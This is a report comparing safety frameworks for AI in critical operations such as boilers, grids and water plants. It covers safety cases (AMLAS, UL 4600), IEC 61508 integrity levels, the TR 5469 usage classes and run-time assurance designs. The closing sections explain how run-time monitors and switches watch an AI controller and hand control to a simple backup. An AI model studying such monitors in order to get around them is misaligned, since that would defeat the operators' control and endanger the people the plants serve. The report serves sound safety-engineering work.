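# How safety frameworks for AI in critical operations compare on safety conditions, authority and escalation

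## What the frameworks are for and how they can be compared

A safety framework for AI in critical operations is a law, standard or guidance document on how to show that an AI system is safe enough to use where failure could do serious harm. A critical operation is an activity whose failure can kill or injure people or cut off an essential service, such as running a power grid, treating drinking water or flying an airliner. The term overlaps with critical infrastructure, which *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026), following European Union usage, defines as the assets and systems that maintain vital functions such as health, safety and economic well-being. An EU directive of 2022 lists eleven sectors, from energy and transport to banking and food. Chemical manufacturing is not among them, but it counts as a critical operation here because an explosion at a chemical plant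 can kill people.

All the frameworks aim at assurance, which means using evidence to justify confidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The use must be stated because evidence that a model forecasts electricity demand well is not evidence that it can safely open a breaker.

### How a plant stays safe without AI

In a steam boiler, for example, a controller reads the pressure and moves the fuel valve to keep it near a chosen value. A separate protection system, with its own pressure sensor, cuts off the fuel if the pressure passes a fixed limit, whatever the reason for the rise. An operator watches from the control room, can take over by hand, and deals with situations the designers did not foresee. A regulator with no stake in production inspects the design, the test records and the training of the staff. The controller, sensors, valves and protection system are all operational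 technology (OT), meaning computers and devices that monitor or control physical processes.

The protection system needs to be independent of the controller. If they shared a sensor, one false reading could make the controller raise the pressure and also keep the protection system from detecting the rise. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, a single fault that disables two protections meant to be independent. The plant also needs a fallback, a safer mode for when the normal controller is out of action. For the boiler, that means manual operation or shutdown.

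With conventional control logic, an engineer can also start from a requirement ("cut the fuel above 10 bar"), find the lines of logic that carry it out, and test them.

### Why a trained model strains these arrangements

Machine learning breaks that last link. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, defines machine learning systems as ones that learn from data without explicit programming. If a trained model takes over the boiler's fuel valve, no line of code determines what it does at 9.8 bar with unusually cold feedwater. Its behaviour depends on a large set of numerical weights, which training adjusted until the outputs fitted the data.

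Engineers can test the model at that point, and a model with fixed weights will normally give the same answer twice. CISA notes that large language models are often an exception, since their engineers usually build in some randomness. But a good answer at one point is weak evidence about untested points, and nobody can test them all. *Standardizing AI Risk Assessments for Critical Infrastructure*, from the American standards institute ANSI, gives the example of a system that balances electrical loads, which may handle routine conditions well but fail in a way that a conventional controller would not when it encounters conditions outside its training data.

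Conditions also change after testing. CISA uses the term model drift for the loss of accuracy that can follow when a model receives data unlike its training data. A change in the production process can be enough to cause it. Maintenance staff can recognize wear in conventional equipment, such as a sticking valve, but a model's outputs can still look plausible as its performance degrades. Many frameworks therefore require a description of the operating domain, the range of circumstances in which a system is designed and shown to work.

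CISA warns that operators who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails, and that decisions nobody can explain are harder for regulators to audit. Sharma and Pursiainen worry more broadly that AI can handle uncertainty that statistics can represent, but the worst infrastructure crises are cascades of failures that no training data contained. They concede that human judgement also gets worse under stress and information overload, so handing control back to a person is not automatically safer.

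The independent protection system is the safeguard least affected by a switch to AI control. A device that cuts the fuel at 10 bar works the same way whether a trained model or a conventional controller moves the valve. But such a system covers only hazards that someone has foreseen and that a sensor can measure.

### How far AI is already in use

Much depends on what the AI can do without a person. Advisory AI produces a forecast or recommendation, and a person decides whether to act on it. AI controllers adjust settings themselves, such as valve positions or doses. AI agents plan and carry out a series of actions towards a goal, often across several computer systems. In the boiler room, advisory AI might suggest a lower pressure, while an AI controller would move the fuel valve. An agent might detect a failing pump, order the part, reschedule maintenance and start the standby boiler.

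Advisory use is well established in grid operations. The Texas grid operator, in ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), described machine-learning tools that give control-room staff real-time insights and recommendations. California's grid operator has gone further in technique, though not in authority. As Khuhro, in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, reports, it runs a set of cooperating agents that analyse more than 500 next-day outage requests each night in under eight minutes. Human reviewers see the evidence and keep the final say. The supplier calls these systems agents, but in this workflow they advise. (Khuhro is an executive of that supplier, OATI.)

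AI that adjusts control settings is rarer, but some industrial plants already use it. At a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, operators of one distillation column used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while recovering waste heat. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* reports that in early 2022 a model trained on a simulator controlled the column for 35 days without a manual takeover or off-specification product. It has since run for more than four years, within fixed limits and with the existing alarms and protection still active. In the first year it used about 40% less steam than manual control. These figures cover only one column and come from a production technology manager at ENEOS Materials, which owns the plant, in an article sponsored by Yokogawa, which supplies the technology. Yokogawa has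 since installed similar AI at an Aramco gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where it directly controls acid gas removal, according to Turbomachinery International (2025).

Water treatment offers a larger case. K-water, South Korea's public water company, uses models that analyse plant data every one to five minutes and then set valve openings, chemical doses and equipment schedules. *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant* (Shin, 2025), a presentation by a K-water employee, describes a programme covering 43 metropolitan plants. The American Water Works Association, whose leaders have visited the Hwaseong plant, also describes AI running that plant's main treatment processes. Shin presents the technology as fully autonomous but gives no figure for how often operators step in.

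Estimates of agent adoption depend heavily on the survey question. S&P Global found that 27% of energy and utility companies describe agentic AI as "fully integrated" across the organisation. A July 2026 survey of industrial cybersecurity, reported in Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026), found that only 5.0% of respondents had agents in production and another 16.2% were running pilots. The S&P Global figure can include agents that draft emails or handle invoices, while the July survey covers only security work on industrial systems, and its sponsors sell security products. Neither measures how many agents can operate physical equipment. Lee, who heads the industrial security company Dragos, writes in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* (2026) that agents are at an exploratory stage in battery,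 solar and wind farms and in mining.

Surveys of AI in general have the same weakness. In Cisco's *2026 State of Industrial AI Report for Utilities* (2026), 62% of more than 175 utility decision-makers reported broad or mature deployment in industrial operations, but the question did not distinguish AI that gives advice from AI that controls operations. It is clearer that adoption is growing than how far it has gone. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) conclude that AI adoption in US critical infrastructure is outpacing the ability to guard against the risks. They compare it with utilities' move onto the internet in the 1990s, which has left utilities struggling with cyber threats ever since.

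### Three questions for comparing the frameworks

The frameworks use different vocabularies and require different evidence, but under any of them an operator must settle safety conditions, authority and escalation before switching on an AI system.

- **Under what conditions may the AI act?** A safety condition is a stated limit or circumstance that must hold for the AI to be allowed to act. For the boiler, one condition might be that two pressure sensors agree.
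- **Who may approve or overrule it?** Authority is the recognised right to approve, operate, overrule or stop the AI.
- **What happens when something goes wrong?** Escalation means passing control or information to a safer mode, a person, a manager or a regulator when a condition is broken.

The answers have to fit together. If the two sensors disagree, someone or something needs the authority to take control of the valve away from the AI, and the fallback has to be ready at that moment. Many organisations have not reached this point. In the Nozomi Networks survey, only 11.9% of respondents had formally mapped which AI-driven decisions could directly affect physical processes, safety systems or continuity of operation.

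An AI system can have different degrees of authority. With a human in the loop, a person approves each action. With a human on the loop, a person supervises and can intervene, but the AI acts without waiting for approval. With a human in command, a person sets the goals and limits within which the AI acts. Suppliers disagree about how much authority industry should eventually give AI. Khuhro treats the human in the loop as a feature that earns operators' trust, while Cisco argues that using AI at scale requires a shift from human-in-the-loop work to machine-to-machine decisions.

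### The four approaches and their legal force

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. AMLAS, a University of York method for machine-learning components, and UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles, both use safety cases.

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on control and protection equipment working correctly. Its main standard, IEC 61508, sets four grades of required reliability for a safety function, called safety integrity levels (SILs). When applied to AI, functional safety relies largely on conventional protection around the model. This includes run-time monitors, which are separate components that watch the AI in operation and can block it or switch it out.

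Aviation regulators look at how developers built the model. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has set out a method of learning assurance, which uses planned checks on data, training and testing to show that a trained model meets its requirements. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has published a roadmap for AI safety assurance.

The remaining approach assigns duties to organisations. The EU AI Act, for example, assigns them to the provider, which develops an AI system or places it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. Guidance from CISA and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also addresses organisations, as do AI developers' policies for their own models.

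ANSI points out that no single standard yet covers AI risk assessment in industrial control from end to end. Some of the most relevant documents are also unfinished. ISO/IEC's *Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) is a technical report that describes methods. A specification intended to build on it, TS 22440, is still in draft, and voting on its part 3 (ISO/IEC, *Functional safety and AI systems*) closed only in April 2026. That same month, Sheh and Stanley announced in *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (2026) that NIST would start work on a version of its risk framework for infrastructure operators. Guidance on agents is newer still. Six agencies from five countries issued *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026) in May.

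| Framework | Issuer and date | Sector | Legal force | Mainly assesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMLAS | University of York, 2021 | Any | Guidance | Component |
| UL 4600 | UL, first issued 2020 | Autonomous vehicles | Voluntary standard | System |
| IEC 61508 | IEC, first issued 1998 | All industry | Voluntary standard | System |
| IEC 61511 | IEC, first issued 2003 | Process industries | Voluntary standard | System |
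| TR 5469 | ISO/IEC, 2024 | Any | Guidance | Component and system |
| TS 22440 | ISO/IEC, in draft | Any | None yet; voluntary once issued | Component and system |
| Machine-learning guidance | EASA, 2024 | Aviation | Guidance | Component and system |
| AI safety assurance roadmap | FAA, 2024 | Aviation | Guidance | System |
| AI Act | European Union, 2024 | Most sectors | Binding, with duties applying in stages | System and general model |
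| AI Risk Management Framework | NIST, 2023 | Any | Guidance | Organisation |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (AI management systems) | ISO/IEC, 2023 | Any | Voluntary standard, open to certification | Organisation |
| Principles for AI in OT | CISA and partners, 2025 | Critical infrastructure | Guidance | Organisation and system |
| Agentic AI guidance | Australian Cyber Security Centre and partners, 2026 | Any | Guidance | Organisation and system |
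| Developers' safety policies | AI companies, from 2023 | Any | Company policy | General model |

Only one framework in the table is binding law, but a customer can write a voluntary standard into a contract, and an inspector can treat it as the benchmark for good practice. For a plant operator, IEC 61508 may therefore matter more day to day than a statute.

The last column affects how to read any comparison. AMLAS covers a machine-learning component, so it should not be expected to name the shift supervisor who may shut down the boiler. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI and sets no pressure limits. A developer's policy for a general model cannot cover the specifics of every plant that will use it. A missing provision is a defect if it falls within the framework's scope. Otherwise, the operator has to fill the gap from another framework, and the danger is in treating one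 certificate or document as if it covered the whole plant.

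## Arguing that a system is safe: the safety case approach

Supporters of safety cases hold that no fixed checklist can fit a novel system. A checklist sums up what engineers learned from earlier designs, and a trained model can fail in ways that no earlier design did. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) points out that machine learning has no established safety practice and that designs vary widely. Developers must therefore be able to explain to others how they made a system safe enough. In a safety case, the developer sets out why a particular system is safe in its particular setting, and a reviewer can challenge each step of the reasoning.

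Safety cases were in use long before they were applied to AI. The UK nuclear industry formally introduced them in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and industries such as rail, defence and aerospace have used them too. Regulators who take this approach set a goal and leave the developer to show how the design meets it. This suits a new technology, but it depends heavily on the quality of the argument and on whoever checks it.

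### What a safety case contains

A claim is a statement about safety that could turn out to be false. The context is the system, setting and conditions the claim covers. Evidence consists of test results, analyses and records. The argument is the reasoning for why the evidence supports the claim, usually made by breaking the claim into smaller ones. A defeater is a reason the claim might be false despite the evidence. Engineers often draw all this as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom.

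Paterson and colleagues use the example of a model that detects stop signs in camera images for a self-driving car. A simplified version of one part of the argument, with illustrative figures and an extra defeater, looks like this:

- **Claim:** The model detects stop signs early enough for the car to stop.
- **Context:** The car drives on UK roads with a specified camera, up to a stated speed, and its brakes perform as they would in the worst road conditions.
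- **Argument:** The car can stop comfortably within 80 metres, and the camera captures each sign many times on the approach. Detecting signs in 95% of the frames taken within 80 metres is therefore enough.
- **Evidence:** The model reached 95% on images that its developers had never seen.
- **Defeater:** The misses may all fall on the same few signs.

A car travelling at 20 metres per second covers the 80 metres in four seconds, so a camera taking 30 frames per second gives the model 120 chances to see the sign. Missing six of those frames at random would do little harm, but mud on a sign is there in every frame and can make the model miss the sign in all of them. If testers pool the frames from all signs, a model that completely misses one sign in twenty can still score 95%. The developer could respond by scoring each sign separately, or by showing that a map would warn the car anyway. Either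 way, the safety case has to change, and the reviewer could spot the problem because the developer had written down the reasoning.

### The six stages of AMLAS

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) is version 1 of AMLAS, the York method for machine-learning components. The more recent article by Paterson and colleagues (2025) divides the final stage into four activities instead of three. Each stage produces a set of documents and a completed argument template, and the templates together form the safety case.

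1. **Scoping.** Engineers take the safety requirements for the whole system and work out which of them fall to the component, whatever technology it uses. The stage produces these allocated requirements and the top claim. The stop-sign model has three: detect signs in 95% of frames within 80 metres, report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.
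2. **Requirements.** Developers translate those needs into measures that suit machine learning. The example uses a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score combines how many signs the model finds, how many of its detections are real, and how well it locates them. The model must keep that score in rain, fog and glare, and when signs are damaged or partly hidden. Experts or simulations then check that the new requirements still express the original ones.
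3. **Data.** Developers specify what makes the data relevant, accurate, balanced and complete, and produce separate sets for development, internal testing and final verification, with a log of how they made them. In the example, the images come from Germany, so staff remove signs that UK roads do not have. They also add synthetic images because the set contains too little heavy rain.
4. **Learning.** The team trains candidate models, tests them and records its choices in a development log. Several candidates may meet the requirements, in which case the team has to weigh missed signs against false ones.
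5. **Verification.** Testers who are independent of the developers use data that the developers have not seen, with deliberately hard cases such as a half-hidden sign in fog and low light. The stage produces the results and a justification of the test data. Mathematical proof can sometimes show that small changes to an image will not alter the output, but current techniques cannot handle many of the networks that industry uses.
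6. **Deployment.** Engineers record what they have assumed about the hardware, software and likely inputs, then test the model in the real system and plan how to monitor it. The car's computer needs a lighter software library that stores the model's weights less precisely, so the engineers run the verification tests again.

Developers move back and forth between the stages. If verification reveals a problem with fog, they may need more foggy images or a different requirement.

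The translation in stage 2 deserves the most suspicion. Mean average precision is an average, so a score of 0.90 does not by itself guarantee any of the three requirements from stage 1. Paterson and colleagues say that developers must demonstrate the link between the score and the requirements, and they list how to define precise safety metrics as one of the method's open questions.

AMLAS also concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples before it is deployed. Its main scope does not cover the large language models behind many AI agents, or reinforcement learning, the reward-guided trial and error used to train the controller at the ENEOS chemical plant. Researchers have applied AMLAS to a reinforcement-learning system that recommends doses for patients with sepsis, but Paterson and colleagues report that the first two stages were a significant challenge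 because the illness and the healthcare setting are complex and highly uncertain. Clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to work together to define unsafe treatment. The UK's Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) includes a mapping to AMLAS and advice on reinforcement learning in its objectives for autonomous systems.

### What healthcare companies were doing

*Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems* (Laher, Brackstone and colleagues, 2022) compared AMLAS with the existing practice of two healthcare manufacturers, through three one-hour workshops with each. One manufacturer's model acts as a second reader of mammograms, and the other's identifies patients at high risk of needing unplanned care.

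Both companies thought they could follow the method, but they judged safety mostly by performance scores. Neither explicitly derived its requirements for the model from an analysis of the wider system. One aimed for a score above 0.80 on "area under the curve", which measures how well a model separates patients who will need care from those who will not. A model can score well on this measure and still perform poorly for one group of patients, and the score does not reflect what happens to a patient the model misses.

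Neither company set explicit safety requirements for its data or kept a model development log for safety purposes. One expected machine-learning engineers to see safety as extra work that takes them away from their main job. It also said spare data for independent verification could be hard to find.

The review found gaps in AMLAS too. Version 1 put most of the responsibility for safe deployment on the manufacturer, although a hospital has to fit the model into its own equipment and procedures. It also had no post-deployment stage. The 2025 account partly fixes this by adding monitoring of both the model and changes around it. Paterson and colleagues describe a prostate cancer tool whose deployment revealed a hazard that the designers had not identified. The tool could correctly detect cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue, so the team reopened its hazard analysis.

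The review is useful evidence that AMLAS requires work the two companies were not doing, but two companies are a small sample. The programme that produced AMLAS also funded the review, and Ibrahim Habli co-wrote both. The review did not test whether the additional work makes products safer.

### From the component to the whole system

AMLAS assumes that engineers have already found the right safety requirements for the whole system, and its argument template includes this as an explicit assumption. If the assumption is wrong, a model can meet every requirement in its safety case and still contribute to an accident.

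York's companion method, SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments), covers this missing part. Developers begin with the system's operating environment and the hazardous situations that could arise there. They then argue that the design can handle those situations, failures of its own parts, and operation outside the intended environment. The resulting safety requirements feed into AMLAS, and the component's finished safety case becomes part of the system's safety case. The later section on conditions covers how to describe and test the operating environment.

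For the boiler, AMLAS could cover a model that moves the fuel valve. A system-level case would also have to cover a jammed valve, a false pressure reading and an operator who takes over too late.

### UL 4600 and the test of field data

UL 4600 applies the same idea to complete autonomous vehicles. The third edition, the most recent, appeared in March 2023 and added examples for trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). The standard prescribes topics that a safety case must address, but it does not set pass/fail criteria or an acceptable level of risk, as UL's *Intent and key principles* explains.

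Much of UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) consists of prompts. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger et al., 2024) describes numbered clauses with "prompt elements" that spell out what the safety case should address. The standard grades these as mandatory, required, highly recommended or recommended, and labels others as pitfalls. A prompt only raises a topic, such as whether a software update calls for new safety measurements. The developer still has to supply the argument, even though the prompts look rather like the checklist that safety cases were meant to replace. The standard's scope also states that the prompt lists are not exhaustive and that meeting the requirements may not be enough for an acceptable safety case.

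A developer needs both a self-assessment and an independent assessment to show conformance with ANSI/UL 4600. Koopman (2021), a principal contributor to the first edition, explains how these worked under that edition in *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*. Experts within the development team carry out the technical assessment, while the independent assessor mainly audits whether the case is complete and traceable. The assessor need not come from outside the company, and the company need not publish the case. This is a weakness in an approach that depends on open challenge, because everyone with the access and knowledge to challenge the argument may work for the company that wrote it.

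UL 4600 assumes that nobody supervises the vehicle as it drives, so it doesn't cover how much human supervision reduces or adds to the risk. An operator of critical infrastructure whose staff supervise an AI system, such as a power company with a control room, would need to address this in its safety case some other way.

The standard's most distinctive feature is the safety performance indicator, which tests the argument against measurements, especially from the field. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines it as a measurement with a threshold, tied to a claim in the safety case. The rate at which one camera misses pedestrians can serve as an indicator if the case includes a claim about how many misses the car can tolerate. A measure of how smoothly the car corners usually doesn't qualify, because no safety claim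 depends on it. If the measurement crosses its threshold, the claim is false and the developer has to correct the case.

Developers must track leading indicators as well as lagging ones. Lagging indicators, such as collisions, count harm after it has happened, while leading indicators, such as unexpected activations of a fail-safe, can reveal problems before anyone gets hurt.

Field data on rare events takes time to interpret. Koopman and Kane give the example of a safety case that allows one incident of a certain type per 100 million kilometres. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 100,000 kilometres a year would average one such incident a year. If incidents happen independently, chance alone would produce two or more in about 26% of years, so a second incident is weak evidence against the claim. Four or more would occur in only about 2% of years. Unlike a car company, the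 operator of a single water plant cannot pool data from a large fleet, so it would have to rely much more on leading indicators, such as how often the existing protection system activates.

Ratiu and colleagues identify eleven ways the indicators could fail. An indicator catches only some violations of its claim, a large safety case contains more claims than anyone can measure, and a warning may come too late to act on. They propose extra indicators to monitor the original ones. One would flag any loss that occurred without a lower-level indicator first crossing its threshold, which would help the developer improve the safety case, but only after the harm. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, propose linking measurements more closely to the risk model behind a system's protective design, to help developers keep the assurance up to date.

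### Bloomfield and Rushby's demand for stronger arguments

Some of the sharpest criticism comes from Bloomfield and Rushby, who were among the first to propose structured safety cases. Their paper *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025) describes three main ways for AI assurance to fail. It may address the wrong risks, use techniques that are too weak for the risks it does address, or fail to communicate its claims to the public and others affected. The paper mainly covers safety frameworks for the most advanced general models, but much of its analysis also applies to a power grid or a chemical plant.

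Bloomfield and Rushby argue that the safety commitments from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul focus too narrowly on existential threats from malicious users, and give too little attention to harm from a system's own faults or from mediocre AI in everyday use. Aviation shows why it matters to identify the right hazards. They say that no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure to verify that the system met its safety requirements. Instead, the requirements themselves, or the analysis behind them, were flawed. In the Boeing 737 crashes involving the MCAS flight-control software, engineers had not dealt with the hazard of a fault in a single sensor, and better testing against the existing requirements would not have solved that problem.

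General-purpose AI makes such mistakes more likely, because its developer does not know where customers will use it. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that whoever builds the application must therefore do the hazard analysis.

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that random testing and red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave, give very little confidence, since nobody understands in detail how a learned model works. The most critical systems may need a failure rate of one per billion hours of operation, or about one in 114,000 years, and engineers cannot establish that by testing alone. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend putting simpler, well-understood guards around the AI, an idea central to functional safety.

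Assurance 2.0 is a method for making safety arguments stricter. It generally requires that if all the smaller claims under a larger claim are true, the larger claim must be true. The developer records every defeater, meaning a reason the argument might be wrong, and either refutes it or accepts it as a remaining risk. The finished argument should be "indefeasible", meaning that reviewers cannot think of any new information that would change their verdict.

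Passing a test is strong evidence that a system is safe only if an unsafe system would probably fail it. If a reviewer thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and a safe model would pass a test 99% of the time, the value of a pass depends on how often an unsafe model would also pass. If it would pass 90% of the time, a pass raises the probability that the model is safe to only 52%. If it would pass 10% of the time, a pass raises that probability to 91%. Many safety cases report a pass but don't address how easily an unsafe system could have passed.

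Bloomfield and Rushby also separate what a test measured from what the developer wants to conclude. For example, a test may show that a model found 95% of the signs in the developer's images, but the useful claim is that the model will find signs on the road. The developer needs a theory to connect the measurement to that claim, and Bloomfield and Rushby say that such theories are missing for AI.

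The standard of indefeasibility is very hard to meet, because whether an argument counts as indefeasible depends on what its reviewers can imagine, and events on an open road or a stressed power grid may go beyond that. Guards ease the problem by shifting part of the argument to equipment that engineers understand better. Koopman (2024) instead redefines the safety case as an argument that engineering work, including learning from the field, has ensured the system meets a comprehensive set of safety constraints. Developers may find this argument easier to support, but it will still omit any constraint that nobody has thought of.

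### Do safety cases work?

Developers who have to argue that a product is safe tend to look for supporting evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby call complacency and confirmation bias the primary hazards in assurance. Besides defeaters, they recommend a counter-case, in which someone argues that the system is unsafe. This is a good remedy if whoever writes the counter-case has enough time, information and independence, which a junior colleague with a deadline probably does not.

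Another objection is that safety cases turn into paperwork. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, and that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for documents that rubber-stamp a decision.

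AI researchers have revived both objections. Feakins and colleagues report Greenblatt's argument that safety cases harm how developers think, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Bowen and colleagues fear that developers can stop testing once they have one compelling case. The reply from Feakins and colleagues implies that these critics are describing bad safety cases. For a proper safety case, they write, developers gather evidence about risk throughout development, and engineers keep revising the case until they retire the system.

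But Feakins and colleagues find similar faults in many of the safety cases that researchers have proposed for advanced AI. These cases are often made after the model is finished and rest on tests that found no dangerous behaviour. Aircraft engineers test engines against bird strikes, but their case for safety also rests on design decisions made years earlier. One proposed AI safety case cites evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, but gives no argument connecting the two. Feakins and colleagues offer an outline that covers each hazard during development, deployment and the period afterwards. It is an illustration, and nobody has yet shown that it leads to safer decisions about a real model.

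There is little evidence that safety cases prevent accidents. Supporters often point to how widely industry uses them. Feakins and colleagues, for example, cite 2014 evidence that three-quarters of UK military aircraft had a safety case in GSN, but this only shows that safety cases are common. Industries that use them also tend to have inspectors, incident reporting and protection systems, so it is hard to isolate the safety case's effect. Individual examples, such as the prostate cancer tool and the Nimrod, support both sides of the argument over whether safety cases work.

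The reply that failures come from bad safety cases is only partly convincing. If capable organisations often produce bad ones, the method has a problem in practice. Its defenders also overlap, since Habli co-wrote the 2026 paper, AMLAS and the healthcare review. The case for using the method with AI is still reasonable, because it exposes assumptions that a test score would hide. But someone has to look for them, so an operator that commissions a safety case should also budget for a reviewer who is free to reject it.

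## Limiting what the AI can do: the functional safety approach

Under the functional safety approach, if engineers cannot show that an AI model is reliable enough, they should keep it out of the safety function or surround it with simpler equipment whose reliability they can show. A safety function is an action that brings a plant to a safe state, or keeps it there, when a particular hazard arises. One example is cutting off the boiler's fuel when the pressure reaches 10 bar.

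If a system uses simple guards of the kind Bloomfield and Rushby recommend, its safety argument depends mostly on the equipment around the model, and on the claim that whatever makes the model fail won't also make that equipment fail.

### Reliability targets in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 ties the quality of the protection to the size of the risk. Engineers estimate how often a hazard would cause harm without protection, and compare that with the rate they can tolerate. Suppose an unprotected boiler would explode once every two years and the tolerable rate is once in 2,000 years. The protection may then fail no more than once in every 1,000 times the boiler needs it. The four safety integrity levels group such targets into bands:

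| SIL | Chance of failure each time the plant needs the function | Rate of dangerous failures in continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 per 100,000 hours to 1 per 1 million hours |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 per 1 million to 1 per 10 million hours |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 per 10 million to 1 per 100 million hours |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 per 100 million to 1 per 1 billion hours |

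The middle column applies to functions that a plant needs no more than once a year, such as the boiler's fuel cut-off. The right-hand column applies to functions in frequent or constant use, such as a car's brakes. The boiler's target of 1 in 1,000 is at the strict end of SIL 2.

Equipment can miss its target through random hardware failures or systematic failures. Random failures include a relay wearing out, and engineers can estimate their rate from field data. Systematic failures come from design mistakes, and IEC 61508 deals with them by prescribing development methods that become stricter as the safety integrity level (SIL) rises.

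A trained model's errors are mostly systematic, since a model with fixed weights normally repeats a mistake when given the same input. But the prescribed methods are designed for software that developers write to meet a specification. Technical report TR 5469, reprinted in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), notes that machine learning depends less on a specification and more on data. Engineers therefore have no established way to claim a SIL for the model itself.

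### How TR 5469 sorts uses of AI

Established functional safety standards do not cover AI, and some forbid it. TR 5469 offers an example of a scheme for deciding what an engineer can do instead. It first asks how close the AI is to the safety function. The boiler examples here are illustrations:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example for the boiler |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, able to make decisions automatically | A model decides when to cut the fuel |
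| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, with no automatic decisions | A model looks for signs of a failing sensor in the protection system |
| B1 | Development tool for a function that can make automatic decisions | A model writes the shutdown logic |
| B2 | Development tool, with no automatic decisions | A model suggests tests to the engineers |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A model moves the fuel valve, and its errors set off the protection system |
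| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A model forecasts steam demand on an isolated computer |

The scheme then classifies the technology by how well existing methods can assure its safety. In Class I, existing functional safety standards are enough. In Class II they are not, but engineers can identify extra methods that fill the gap. In Class III, no known methods reduce the risk sufficiently. A single system can contain components from more than one class. The ordinary software libraries that run a neural network may be Class I, while the deep-learning model is more likely to be Class II or III.

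At Level D, an engineer can use any class, because the AI is separate from the safety function. Level D is also the only level at which the model may keep learning in use. Class III has no recognised route to acceptance at any other level.

An AI controller that moves the fuel valve is at Level C even though it is outside the safety function, because its mistakes determine how often the protection has to act. If the model belongs to Class III, the engineer must choose a technology that is easier to assess or restrict the model until it qualifies for Level D. The engineer's options therefore depend heavily on whether an assessor puts a deep network in Class II or Class III, and the scheme leaves much of that decision to judgement.

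### The draft successor and the version for cars

TS 22440 is meant to add requirements to what is now only guidance. Its three parts cover requirements, guidance and examples. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body, describes part 1 as covering AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions around AI, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. Engineers are to use it with existing functional safety standards, so it will supplement IEC 61508. BSI's *Artificial intelligence*, from the British standards body, gives part 2 a matching scope. BSI also says the series will include details on machine learning and general advice on how security threats can affect safety. Operators cannot rely on the text in a contract while it is in draft. Its value will depend partly on whether it gives firmer rules for separating Class II from Class III.

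Carmakers have their own specification for AI in vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, published in late 2024. They already use ISO 26262, which adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles, and ISO 21448, which covers systems that work as designed but perform too poorly to be safe, such as a camera that low sun can blind. Wolny, Vock and colleagues (2025), in *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications*, explain that the key deliverable of PAS 8800 is a safety case, in which developers use properties of the AI system to argue that no unreasonable risk remains. This safety case can form part of a larger one that an assessor checks under UL 4600. TR 5469 and TS 22440, which come from the group that maintains IEC 61508, do not use safety cases.

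It is too early to say how well PAS 8800 works. Just before it appeared, *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) concluded that the methods then in use could not deal with the problems inherent in AI systems. One of its examples, which also matters outside the car industry, is that fine-tuning a validated general model for a particular task changes its weights, so the earlier validation no longer holds.

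### Run-time assurance, step by step

Run-time assurance is a design that lets a complex controller run a system as long as simpler equipment can take over in time. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed an early version in the 1990s under the name Simplex, and the standard ASTM F3269 sets out the design for aircraft. It works as follows:

1. The complex controller, which may be a trained model, proposes a command.
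2. A run-time monitor compares the command and the state of the system with fixed limits.
3. If both are within the limits, a switch passes the command on. Otherwise, the switch disconnects the complex controller.
4. A simple backup takes over and brings the system back to a safe state.

Engineers can then focus their assurance work on the monitor, switch and backup. They have to show that the monitor will detect the problem, that the switch will work, and that the backup can recover from any state the AI might leave the system in.

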